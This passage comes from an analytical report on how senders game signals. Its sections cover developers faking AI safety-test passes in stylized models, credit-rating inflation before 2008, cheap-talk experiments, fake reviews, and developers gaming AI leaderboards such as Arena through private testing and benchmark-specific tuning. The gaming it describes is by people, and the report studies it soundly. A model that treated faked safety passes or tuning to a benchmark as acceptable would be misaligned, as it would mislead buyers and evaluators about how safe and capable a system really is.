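The platform's incentives depend on what accuracy costs and what commission it charges. If it can identify every good seller for free, it has nothing to gain from inflating bad sellers' ratings. If accuracy is expensive, it may even profit from paying to make bad sellers harder to recognize. A higher commission gives it more reason to be accurate, because good sellers keep less of their profits and are easier to drive away. Lowering the commission from 0.72 to 0.45 would raise the limit on β from 42% to 65%. Buyers can therefore benefit when a platform charges sellers more.

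## How unequal stakes break the limits on gaming

A marketplace that inflates its sellers' ratings earns commission on every sale, while its buyers bear the losses from bad purchases. Stakes, meaning what each party gains or loses from the audience's decision, are often this unequal. A sender may have far more to gain than its audience has to lose, or the decision may hurt someone other than the person who makes it. One occasion may matter more than all the others combined, and some senders can keep their gains without bearing their losses. These inequalities weaken different limits on gaming, and some have a much larger effect than others.

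### A sender with much more to gain

In the original faking game, developers with unsafe models lost 1 by faking a pass and gained 4 if a buyer trusted the pass. Buyers gained 2 from trusting a safe model and lost 3 from trusting an unsafe one, and 30% of developers had safe models. The table shows what happens when one side's stakes rise. The calculations are this report's own and use invented numbers, and the totals are for 100 developers.

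| | Original game | Developer gains 10, not 4 | Buyer loses 18, not 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe developers who fake | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| Passes that buyers trust | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Buyer's belief after a pass | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Information in the result, in bits | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Sales by safe developers | 7.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Buyers' total gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the formula for the faking rate implied, raising the developer's gain doesn't increase faking. It does make buyers more suspicious, so the makers of safe models sell to 3 buyers instead of 7.5. Raising the buyer's loss reduces faking, because buyers who could lose 18 will trust a pass only if they are at least 90% sure of it. Makers of unsafe models can therefore fake far fewer passes before buyers stop buying.

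The signal-jamming model and the model of unequal gaming ability had no such ceiling on gaming. Only the limit on influence held in all three models.

Even in the faking game, the limit on gaming holds only if enough buyers are suspicious. Suppose some buyers trust every pass, perhaps because they have little to lose. If they are more than 25% of the market, their purchases alone make faking profitable. Every unsafe developer then fakes, and careful buyers stop trusting passes. If a trusted fake is worth 10 instead of 4, just over 10% of buyers is enough to cause this. A higher gain for developers is therefore much more dangerous when some of the audience will trust the signal regardless.

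### A buyer who does not bear the loss

Suppose that trusting an unsafe model causes a loss of 18, of which 0.8 falls on the buyer and 17.2 on others. The buyer might be a company whose AI system mostly harms its customers or strangers when it fails. Such a buyer will trust any model with at least a 0.8/(0.8 + 2) = 28.6% chance of being safe. Since 30% of models are safe, it would buy one without any test.

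Nothing then restrains the unsafe developers, so all 70 fake a pass, and buyers trust every one. In the next table, the total loss stays at 18 and only the buyer's share of it changes.

| Loss borne by buyer | Unsafe developers who fake | Passes that buyers trust | Unsafe models bought | Total loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 70 | 1,204 |
| 1 | 86% | 25% | 15 | 255 |
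| 3 | 29% | 25% | 5 | 75 |
| 18 | 5% | 25% | 0.8 | 0 |

In the top row, buyers gain 4 in total, unsafe developers make 210 after paying for their fakes, and safe developers sell all 30 of their models, so nobody involved in the sales has reason to complain. But outsiders lose 1,204. A survey of buyers' beliefs would find no problem, because buyers correctly think that 30% of passing models are safe.

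Raising buyers' share of the loss slightly, from 0.8 to 1, makes them unwilling to buy an untested model and cuts the loss to outsiders by almost four fifths. The share at which they refuse depends on the invented numbers, but such a threshold exists wherever buyers would otherwise trust a model without evidence. Above it, the remaining harm falls only gradually as buyers' share rises.

### One occasion worth more than the rest

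In the earlier example of the honesty condition, a developer would turn down any gain from exaggerating up to 4.5. Suppose most exaggerations would gain it 2, but exaggerating one claim, perhaps about the product its future depends on, would gain it 20. The developer will lie only about that claim. Even if the audience were certain to catch the lie, the limit would rise only to 9.

A long record of honesty in small matters does not help the audience predict whether a developer will lie when the gain is large. Suppose that 80% of developers would never lie, while the other 20% would lie only for a gain of 20. Both groups report truthfully in small matters, so by Bayes' rule the audience should still put the chance that a developer would never lie at 80%, whether it has seen ten such reports or a thousand.

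The prospect of a large lie can make even a selfish developer more honest beforehand. Suppose the occasion worth 20 is ten periods away. By lying then, the developer will gain 20 and lose 4.5 in expected future trust. That net gain of 15.5 is worth about 5.4 today, which raises the value of the audience's trust to the developer from 9 to 14.4. The developer will now turn down gains of up to 7.2 from small exaggerations, instead of up to 4.5. The enemy in Sobel's model also waits for one big lie.

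### Starting small

An audience can try to expose bad senders before much is at stake. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who choose together how much to risk on their relationship, then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray each other. They begin with low stakes and raise them over time. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) shows that this lets good partners cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

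The stakes must not rise too quickly, or bad partners will behave well until a betrayal is worth more. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, analyze a manager who gives a worker more responsibility after each success. The worker earns 1 per unit of stake by cooperating, or x per unit by betraying the manager, which ends the relationship. If the stake is α now and α′ in the next period, betraying now earns αx, while waiting one period to do it earns α + δα′x. The worker is indifferent between the two when

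α′/α = (1 − 1/x)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth 10, so a worker who could gain x = 20 by betraying the manager will eventually do so. By the formula, this worker will wait if the stakes are growing by more than about 5.6% per period. At that rate, the stakes take about 43 periods to rise from a tenth of their full level to the full level. Workers with less to gain take longer to expose. A worker with x = 12 will wait if the stakes are growing by more than 1.9% per period, and at that rate the same increase takes about 125 periods.

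The manager will also be tempted to raise the stakes faster than planned. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, every bad worker betrays the manager in the first period, but the stakes are planned to reach their maximum only in period 30. A manager who sees the worker cooperate at first knows that the worker is good and wants to move to full stakes at once. Bad workers who foresee this would cooperate in the first period too. When Hua and Watson rule out plans that the manager would want to change in this way, the stakes still start small and rise gradually, but different bad workers betray the manager at different times.

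Senders may also need to start small if they don't know what the audience will do with their information. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an adviser whose client may secretly have different aims. A biased client sometimes follows the advice against its own interests, because the adviser would stop giving useful information if it discovered the bias. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes start small and increase. The larger the conflict, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow.

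Laboratory results are mixed. In an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, cited by Hua and Watson, people who could choose the stakes in a two-period prisoner's dilemma used low stakes first to achieve cooperation. But Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, found in both theory and experiments that gradual trust sometimes left players with less in total than a simple choice between full trust and none. While the stakes are low, partners miss the larger gains of full cooperation.

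Starting small works only if the audience can raise the stakes in small steps up to the largest one. Suppose that the largest gain from lying is 20 and the next largest is 2. A developer that lies on the smaller occasion gets 2, while one that waits gets a small reward for honesty now and a gain worth 18 after discounting. Every developer that would lie for 20 therefore tells the truth on the smaller occasion, and the audience can't learn from it which developers would lie later. Hua and Watson note that if a manager could choose only between no trust and full trust, there would be no cooperation when good workers were rare enough. An audience faces the same choice when deciding whether to believe a claim about an event that can happen only once.

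### Contests in which losers pay nothing

A company can't lose more than it owns. If a lie gains it 20 and the authorities catch half of all lies, they would need a fine of 40 to deter it. But a company with assets of 10 can pay no more than 10, so its average loss from lying is only 5, and raising the fine above 10 has no effect.

Competition makes this worse if winning is worth far more than coming close. In *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2018) studied contests in which a fixed number of winners share the rewards and everyone else gets nothing. Contestants know their true scores and can manipulate them, but manipulation may lower the score, and it may greatly reduce the value of winning. They proved that if there are enough contestants, all of them manipulate in equilibrium.

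An original example shows how this happens. Suppose that true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the contestant with the highest final score wins a prize. Manipulation is equally likely to raise or lower a score by 0.1. A winner who manipulated gets only half the prize's value, perhaps because the truth comes out later.

With two contestants, manipulation is a bad idea. A contestant with a true score of 0.5 has a 50% chance of beating an honest rival either way, so manipulating only halves the value of winning. But with 27 contestants, everyone manipulates. Even a contestant with a perfect true score has only a 26% chance of winning honestly against 26 manipulators. Manipulating raises that chance to 53%, just enough to make up for the halved prize. Manipulation makes scores noisier without raising them on average, and the winner gets half of what an honest winner would have received.

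Lagziel and Lehrer explain that weak contestants start this process because they have almost no chance of winning honestly and lose nothing if manipulation backfires. As the field grows, stronger contestants end up in the same position, until the best ones have to manipulate too.

A tiny penalty for losers could discourage the weakest contestants. In the example with 27 contestants, a contestant with a true score of 0.5 would stop manipulating if losers who manipulated had to pay a millionth of the prize. But inspections cost money, and the result still holds if losers face a penalty only with a small probability that shrinks as the number of contestants grows. Organizers who check only the winners therefore leave the main incentive in place. Lagziel and Lehrer also argue that heavier penalties may not help for long, because contestants choose their methods after seeing the rules and can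 find milder or less obvious ways to cheat.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. Investors originally paid for the ratings. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) explains that the agencies began charging the bonds' issuers instead in the early 1970s, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share rating books without paying. An issuer pays one fee for an assessment and another if it wants the rating published, so an agency earns less when the rating is low and the issuer chooses not to publish it.

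By the end of 2008, investors held more than $11 trillion of structured products in the United States. To make one, a bank pools many loans and divides the right to the repayments into slices, called tranches. The lowest tranches absorb the first losses, so the top ones can be safer than the loans behind them. About 60% of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Many of these ratings turned out to depend on very optimistic assumptions. In 2007, for example, Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it would break down if they fell by 2%.

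The agencies replied that they could not be lax because their reputations were at stake. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested this argument with a model and found that it holds only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating complex products becomes a major source of income, there is always some probability that the agency is too lax.

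The honesty condition gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose an agency assesses one complex product per period and earns 1 for rating it AAA but nothing for refusing. Half of the products deserve the rating, so an honest agency earns an average of 0.5 per period from rating them. If the market catches an inflated rating 10% of the time and δ is 0.9, inflating a rating earns the agency 1 but costs it, on average, 0.9 of a period's total honest income. Honesty therefore pays only if the agency earns at least another 0.61 per period from other work, or 55% of its total honest income. Other work helps because lying puts that income at risk without increasing it.

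In the model of Mathis and colleagues, a rating agency is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough. The fee it can charge for a high rating rises with its reputation, so the most trusted agency has the strongest temptation to inflate them.

Several studies found inflated ratings. Mathis and colleagues report that, other things equal, the three main agencies gave AAA ratings to a growing proportion of subprime mortgage securities, which are backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit, over the preceding eight years. The most direct evidence comes from Griffin and Tang (2012). *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* compared one agency's ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), structured products that often contained slices of other structured products, with the output of the agency's own model. The AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger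 than the model implied. The agency made its biggest adjustments when the model supported only a small AAA tranche, and the CDOs with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

Rivalry between agencies probably contributed. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* shows that agencies raised CDO ratings above their models' output when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated, yet these tranches defaulted more often than those with one rating. Jeon and Lovo cite other evidence that competition from Fitch made the ratings of the two larger agencies less informative. But they also describe competition having the opposite effect in insurance, where S&P entered the market with stricter standards than the existing monopolist.

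Some investors had little choice but to rely on the ratings. From the 1930s, American regulators wrote ratings into their rules for banks and later for other institutions. Under these rules, a bond with a high enough grade was cheaper for these investors to hold, or was the only kind they could buy. An agency could therefore sell access to these buyers even if nobody believed its ratings. Jeon and Lovo cite a study of a smaller agency, DBRS, whose ratings began to affect bond yields more after regulators recognized it in 2003, especially near the cutoff grade in the rules. The major agencies also remained powerful after the crisis damaged their reputations.

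These investors resemble the buyers in the faking game who trust every pass. Stricter rules for them can make the problem worse. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) found that when an agency sells to both constrained and unconstrained investors, raising the minimum quality that constrained investors must buy increases rating inflation. The state of the economy also matters, because it changes how much an agency can earn now and how much its reputation is worth later. In the model in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro), an agency is more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom.

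Substantial evidence also indicates that the ratings were better than this history suggests. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Ospina and Uhlig found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013, and that subprime AAA securities did particularly well. They concluded that AAA securities were only modestly misrated, and challenged the view that bad mortgage ratings were a major cause of the crisis. *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, NBER's summary of their work, puts total losses on the mortgage securities they studied at under $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value.

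The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends charging issuers for ratings, points out that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley argue that reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium, except for a distortion that arises because issuers can hide ratings they dislike. They also point to regulators' reliance on ratings.

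These findings can largely be reconciled. Ospina and Uhlig studied mortgage securities, while the strongest evidence of inflated ratings concerns CDOs. Ratings can also rank bonds correctly while making all of them look too safe. That would do little harm to an investor who only compares bonds, but it matters to one whose rules depend on a bond reaching a certain grade. The evidence therefore supports Mathis and colleagues on the weakness of reputation in the CDO market, but it doesn't show that ratings in general had become uninformative.

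Mathis and colleagues proposed having a central platform pay the agencies, so that issuers could not reward lenient ones. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required American regulators to remove ratings from their rules and to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to structured products. Assigning agencies would resemble the audit reform in Gujarat. Removing ratings from the rules addresses a different problem, the captive audience, but Jeon and Lovo note that many private contracts and investment guidelines also rely on ratings.

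### Which limits fail

The table sets out how each inequality affects gaming effort, influence and informativeness.

| Inequality | Gaming effort | Influence on beliefs | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender gains far more than the audience loses | Capped in the faking game, but not when more gaming always raises the score | Limited | Falls towards zero if senders differ in gaming ability |
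| The decider escapes most of the loss | All unsafe developers fake | Beliefs are right on average but no longer restrain decisions | Falls to zero in the faking game |
| One occasion outweighs the rest | Low until that occasion | Large if the audience doesn't know how much the sender stands to gain | High on small matters, but on the large one depends on how many senders would never lie |
| Losses are capped and only winners gain | All contestants manipulate if there are enough of them | Limited if the audience expects manipulation | Falls as scores become noisier |

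The limit on influence is the hardest to break, but it protects an audience only if that audience knows what senders stand to gain, and it does not protect outsiders harmed by the audience's decisions.

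## Whether real audiences correct for gaming

In the signal-jamming model, senders with more to gain did more gaming but never fooled the audience, because it knew exactly how much to subtract. In the earlier example, every sender added 2 points, which raised one sender's score from 10 to 12. A reader who expects the gaming subtracts those 2 points and estimates that sender's quality at 9.6, but a reader who takes the score to be honest subtracts nothing and estimates it at 11.2.

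That error of 1.6 doubles whenever B, the value to the sender of each unit of belief, doubles.

| B | Points of gaming | Estimate if the reader subtracts all of it | Half of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 9.6 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

Influence therefore has a ceiling only if the reader continues to correct fully for gaming as the stakes rise. Knowing that senders exaggerate isn't enough. A reader who always subtracts half of the gaming makes half the error of a reader who subtracts none, but that error has no ceiling either.

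### When only some readers are credulous

Many audiences probably contain both credulous readers, who subtract nothing for gaming, and skeptical ones, who subtract the right amount. In the jamming example, the skeptics don't protect the credulous readers. Each extra point of gaming raises every reader's estimate by 0.8, whether or not that reader has already subtracted 2, so senders add 2 points whatever the mix of readers.

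The mix of readers does change whether senders would want gaming banned. With only skeptical readers, the sender in the example ends up with 44, less than the 48 it would get if nobody gamed, so it would welcome a ban that applied to everyone. If half the readers are credulous, the average estimate is 10.4, which is worth 52 to the sender, or 48 after subtracting the gaming cost of 4. If more than half are credulous, senders do better than they would if nobody gamed and have no reason to want a ban. The threshold is one half for any values of B, the cost of gaming and the weight on the score.

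Credulous readers can also make cheap talk more informative to everyone else. In the earlier example, a developer wants customers to overestimate its model's reliability by b points. If all customers are skeptical, they can't trust an exact figure, because nothing stops the exaggeration from growing. Credulous customers limit the exaggeration, because the developer doesn't want them to overestimate by more than b points.

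An original calculation shows where it stops. Suppose the scale has no top or bottom, a share n of customers is credulous, and every developer adds a points to the truth. Skeptical customers subtract a and learn the true figure, while credulous ones overestimate it by a. Any further exaggeration would raise both groups' estimates equally, so the developer stops where the average estimate is b points too high:

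n × a = b, or a = b/n.

If b is 5, developers add 25 points when a fifth of customers are credulous and 100 when only a twentieth are. Each credulous customer is therefore misled by more when there are fewer of them. The skeptics have little reason to educate them, because if every customer were skeptical, developers would make only vague claims. On a real scale, which has a maximum, many of the inflated claims would cluster at the top, as they did in Kartik's model of lying costs.

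### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's theory by having volunteers play it as a game. One player learns a hidden fact and sends a message about it to another, whose choice affects what both earn. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) confirmed the theory's basic prediction that messages carry less information when the players' interests are further apart. But senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the most informative equilibrium allows. Despite this extra communication, average earnings for both roles were very close to the prediction.

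Later experiments repeated the pattern. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviewed 25 years of them and found little or no support for the prediction that senders divide the scale into intervals. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true figure, so receivers can infer more than they could in equilibrium.

A popular explanation starts with people who tell the truth and believe what they hear, and assumes that everyone else thinks only a few steps beyond them. The developer at 40 in the earlier cheap-talk example would say 45 or 50, depending on how many steps ahead it expected the customer to think. A customer who thinks as many steps ahead as the developer correctly infers 40, but one who is a step behind infers 45, as the developer wanted. The messages contain more information than the theory predicts, but only some receivers interpret them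 correctly.

The difficulty of the game may explain part of the departure from theory. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese volunteers played a version with five possible states of the world and a simpler one with three. They also overcommunicated, but they played closer to equilibrium in the simpler game.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied senders who can stay silent about their quality. In theory, silence should not help a sender with unfavorable information. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If receivers assumed that silent senders were average, senders at 4 and 5 would reveal their quality, and the average among the rest would be 2. Receivers who worked this out would lower their estimate to 2, so senders at 3 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst senders are silent and everyone knows it.

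The volunteers did not get that far. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. In the example, if a receiver estimated silent senders at 2.5, senders at 1 and 2 would both stay silent, and the receiver would overestimate them by 1 on average.

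That kind of feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, but a customer who picks a model based on its published scores may never find out how the rejected models would have performed.

### Stock tips and fake reviews

Professional investors get more practice than laboratory volunteers and have more money at risk. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) used trading records from the New York Stock Exchange to study how investors react to stock analysts' recommendations. Analysts tend to be too favorable, especially if they are affiliated with the underwriter, the bank that sells the company's new shares to investors. The table shows how trading changed after each recommendation.

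| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |

Large traders, who are mostly institutions, treated "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", and they discounted affiliated analysts' advice more heavily. Small traders took the recommendations literally. An earlier version of the study, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, reported that small traders did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, and that their naive trading earned them lower returns than a standard benchmark would predict.

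The two groups reacted differently to the same recommendations, which is good evidence of a mixed audience but weaker evidence of why they differed. Small traders may be naive, or they may find it too much work to investigate each analyst's incentives. Malmendier and Shanthikumar discuss both explanations. The large traders' reactions also don't show that they discounted the recommendations by exactly the right amount.

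Senders may serve the two groups separately. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, cite earlier findings that analysts often publish overly optimistic recommendations to generate trades from ordinary investors, while giving useful information to a few fund managers through social networks. If the most skeptical readers can get better information in private, they have less reason to press for an honest public signal.

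Fake reviews offer another test of whether audiences correct for gaming. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied products sold on Amazon. Sellers promote their products in private online groups and pay customers to buy them, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*). The researchers collected data on these groups by hand, then tracked the products' ratings, reviews, sales ranks, advertising and prices.

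*The Market for Fake Reviews* found that sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. The purchases coincided with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's average rating and number of reviews. The paper used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of manipulating ratings from other influences on sales, and found that the effect was large.

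But a large effect on sales doesn't prove that shoppers take ratings at face value. Senders in the jamming model gained by gaming even though readers made no mistake on average. Similarly, shoppers who assumed that all ratings were a little inflated would discount an honest seller's ratings, and that seller would then gain by buying reviews. The analyst study is a better test because it compares two groups of readers.

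The sales effect does show that sellers could still benefit from gaming ratings. The researchers documented large and active online markets for fake reviews, according to INFORMS, yet ratings still influenced what people bought.

### Using a signal that nobody trusts

Readers who distrust a signal may still use it. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards that rank language models. Seven knew that developers can tune models to a fixed benchmark, and five raised the possibility of manipulated votes on leaderboards where users compare models' answers. All eight expressed distrust, yet Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they still used rankings as a rough guide. One said a ranking was "like a prior to somehow limit my search space".

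That guide can't have mattered much to some of the interviewees. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on their own tests. Several waited to see whether others took up a new model before trying it. The sample was small and came largely from one university, and Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to researchers in general.

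Pressure to use rankings differed between fields. All three researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies language models most directly, said their reviewers expected comparisons with the leading models. Researchers in human-computer interaction, computer systems and privacy reported no such pressure. A researcher who must satisfy reviewers has a reason to follow a ranking even if it is wrong.

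Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that leaderboards are valuable as coordination devices and shared reference points, not because they are accurate. Suppose a researcher choosing between two models gains 1 by using the better one and 3 by using the same one as colleagues, because they can then share code and compare results. If everyone else uses the top-ranked model, a researcher who knows that the other one is better still gains 3 by following the ranking and only 1 by ignoring it, so everyone may follow the ranking even if they all know it is wrong.

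This removes the feedback that was supposed to limit gaming. In the faking game, buyers who doubted a pass could decline to buy, which reduced the reward for faking. Here doubt doesn't change anyone's choice, so a developer that reaches the top by gaming gains as much as it would if people believed the ranking. To change this, users would have to switch to a better ranking together.

The desire to coordinate also spreads the errors of credulous readers to skeptical ones. Suppose investors are valuing the sender that scored 12 in the jamming example. Credulous investors value it at 11.2. Skeptical investors know that 9.6 is the best estimate, but they may want to sell their shares later, so they also care what others will pay. If they put a weight of r on the average valuation and 1 − r on their own estimate, then

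skeptics' valuation = (1 − r) × 9.6 + r × average valuation.

The average includes the skeptics' own valuations, so their error works out to a fraction rn/(1 − r + rn) of the credulous investors' error, where n is the credulous share. If r is 0.9 and n is 0.2, that fraction is 64%, and the skeptics value the sender at about 10.6. The average valuation is then the same as if 71% of investors were credulous and the rest ignored them.

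This can happen even if every investor is skeptical. If each assumes that a fifth of the others are credulous, they will all value the sender at about 10.6, at least until they notice that nobody values it at 11.2.

Some people only need to predict a ranking. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner described bets worth millions of dollars on the outcome of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. He said people placed these bets while prominent people in the industry were openly discussing how developers game the leaderboard. A bettor who expects a developer to game its way to first place can profit by betting on that developer.

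*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI developers and benchmarks. It assumes that capital responds to scores and public sentiment, so its results are not evidence of how much real investors in AI companies rely on scores they distrust.

### Sources whose bias readers never learn

Experience does not always teach an audience how much to subtract. Suppose every score from one sender contains the same amount of gaming, but readers don't know that amount. Their best guess is 2 points, with a variance of 1, and quality has a mean of 8 and a variance of 4, as before. After enough scores, luck averages out and readers learn that quality and gaming add up to 12, for example. They still can't tell how much of the 12 is gaming. Their best estimate of quality is

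8 + 4/(4 + 1) × (12 − 10) = 9.6,

with a remaining variance of 0.8. This is as much as the audience in the original example learned from one noisy score, and here no number of further scores will improve it.

Senders can exploit this kind of uncertainty. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that readers who reason perfectly may never learn the truth, even from endless messages, if they are unsure of the source's motives. For example, suppose an institute publishes a series of studies on whether a product is safe. Only the institute sees each study's actual result, which is right 75% of the time, so an honest institute will report "safe" 75% of the time if the product is safe and 25% of the time if it isn't.

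Another kind of institute might want people to think the product is safe whether or not it is. Saying "safe" every time would expose it, so it ignores its own results and says "safe" at random in 75% of its reports, the same share as an honest institute would if the product were safe.

Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that the product is safe and 80% sure that the institute is honest. If the institute reports "safe" 75% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the reader's belief in safety to 83%, and it stays there however many more reports appear. The reader's trust in the institute falls to 67%, even if the institute is honest.

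A malevolent institute, like the enemy in Sobel's model, wants readers to believe the opposite of the truth, so it reverses every result. If 75% of the reports in a run are "safe", either the product is safe and the institute is honest, or the product is unsafe and the institute is malevolent. A reader with the same starting beliefs as before ends up 80% sure that the product is safe. A second reader, who initially trusts the institute just as much but is only 10% sure that the product is safe, ends up 31% sure that it is safe and 31% sure that the institute is honest. Both have reasoned correctly from the same reports, but they will never agree about the product or the institute.

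The enemy in Sobel's model could not keep this up, because the audience learned the right answer after each message. In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, readers must act without having seen the right answer. They can be sure of learning the truth only if every kind of source sends a different mix of messages in each state of the world, and no kind's mix in one state matches another kind's mix in the other state.

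Giving readers the option to pay for a fact-check doesn't solve the problem, because too few of them buy one for sources to change their behavior. Some readers also pay for checks they don't need. If sources care about their reputations, they may stop imitating or reversing honest reports, though for some kinds of source, messages then carry no information at all.

Cheng and Hsiaw also find that a policymaker trying to protect readers may prefer to limit how many messages a source can send. If the institute in the example could publish just one report, a dishonest institute that wanted the product to look safe would say "safe". The first reader's belief in safety would rise from 50% to 67% instead of 83%. But an honest institute studying an unsafe product could no longer prove that it was unsafe through a long run of mostly unfavorable reports.

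## AI leaderboards

Since 2025, researchers have studied AI leaderboards closely enough to test the four views of gaming against detailed evidence.

### How leaderboards rank models

A test-based leaderboard gives every model the same questions. Many of these leaderboards combine dozens of separate tests. MMLU, for example, covers 57 academic subjects. The organizers can average a model's scores on these tests or count how often it beats each of the other models.

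The best-known vote-based leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then estimates the strength of each model by assuming that a model of strength A beats one of strength B with probability

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

Arena estimates each AI model's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, then converts the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

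Leads near the top are much smaller than that. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the first-place model had a win rate of only 58% against the twentieth-place model, a lead of about 56 points. By late 2026, Arena's text leaderboard had about 300 models and more than 5 million votes, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Arena's more specialized leaderboards, such as the one for code, have closer to 100,000 votes.

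### Testing in private and publishing the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. In the same period, it counted 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

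The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if every version is equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release according to internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

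A rough calculation shows how much luck alone can raise the best score. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so if these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the error is about 10 points. The best of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Judging by the gaps in the experiment, 20 points could move a model up about five places. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that also differed in quality and found larger gains, but they report inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

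Hays and colleagues say that Arena still offered private testing in 2026. They point out that developers cannot benefit from noise in private tests if the public ranking uses only votes cast after release. But a developer can still choose the version that Arena's voters like best, even if another version would be more useful elsewhere.

Private testing also gives developers users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while one from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in at most 3.3%.

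The researchers measured the effect of this data by training models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test that uses Arena-style questions. That is a gain of about 200 Elo points, ten times the gain from luck calculated above. The training had limited benefits on other tasks, so much of the gain probably did not reflect general improvement in the model.

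Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. Arena's operators published a response, and Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problems is debated.

The Llama 4 release showed a simpler way to game the ranking. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation that differed from the one Meta released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they updated their policies. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower.

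Some developers privately tested many versions and others tested one, and readers did not know which developers had tested many. If every developer had done the same amount of private testing, readers could have adjusted for it. Frankel and Kartik's model includes the same kind of hidden difference in gaming ability.

Reputation could restrain only gaming that outsiders could see. Anyone could compare the released Llama 4 model with the one on the leaderboard, and people noticed the difference within days. Private versions appeared under false names, so a developer that tested 27 of them was unlikely to be discovered until researchers collected the data to count them.

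### Why the ranking may never settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a test-based leaderboard as a contest between developers. Each developer has a model of fixed quality, which its rivals know but the leaderboard's designer does not. The developer chooses how much effort to put into training that helps only on the benchmark. Its reward depends on its rank, so

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of its effort.

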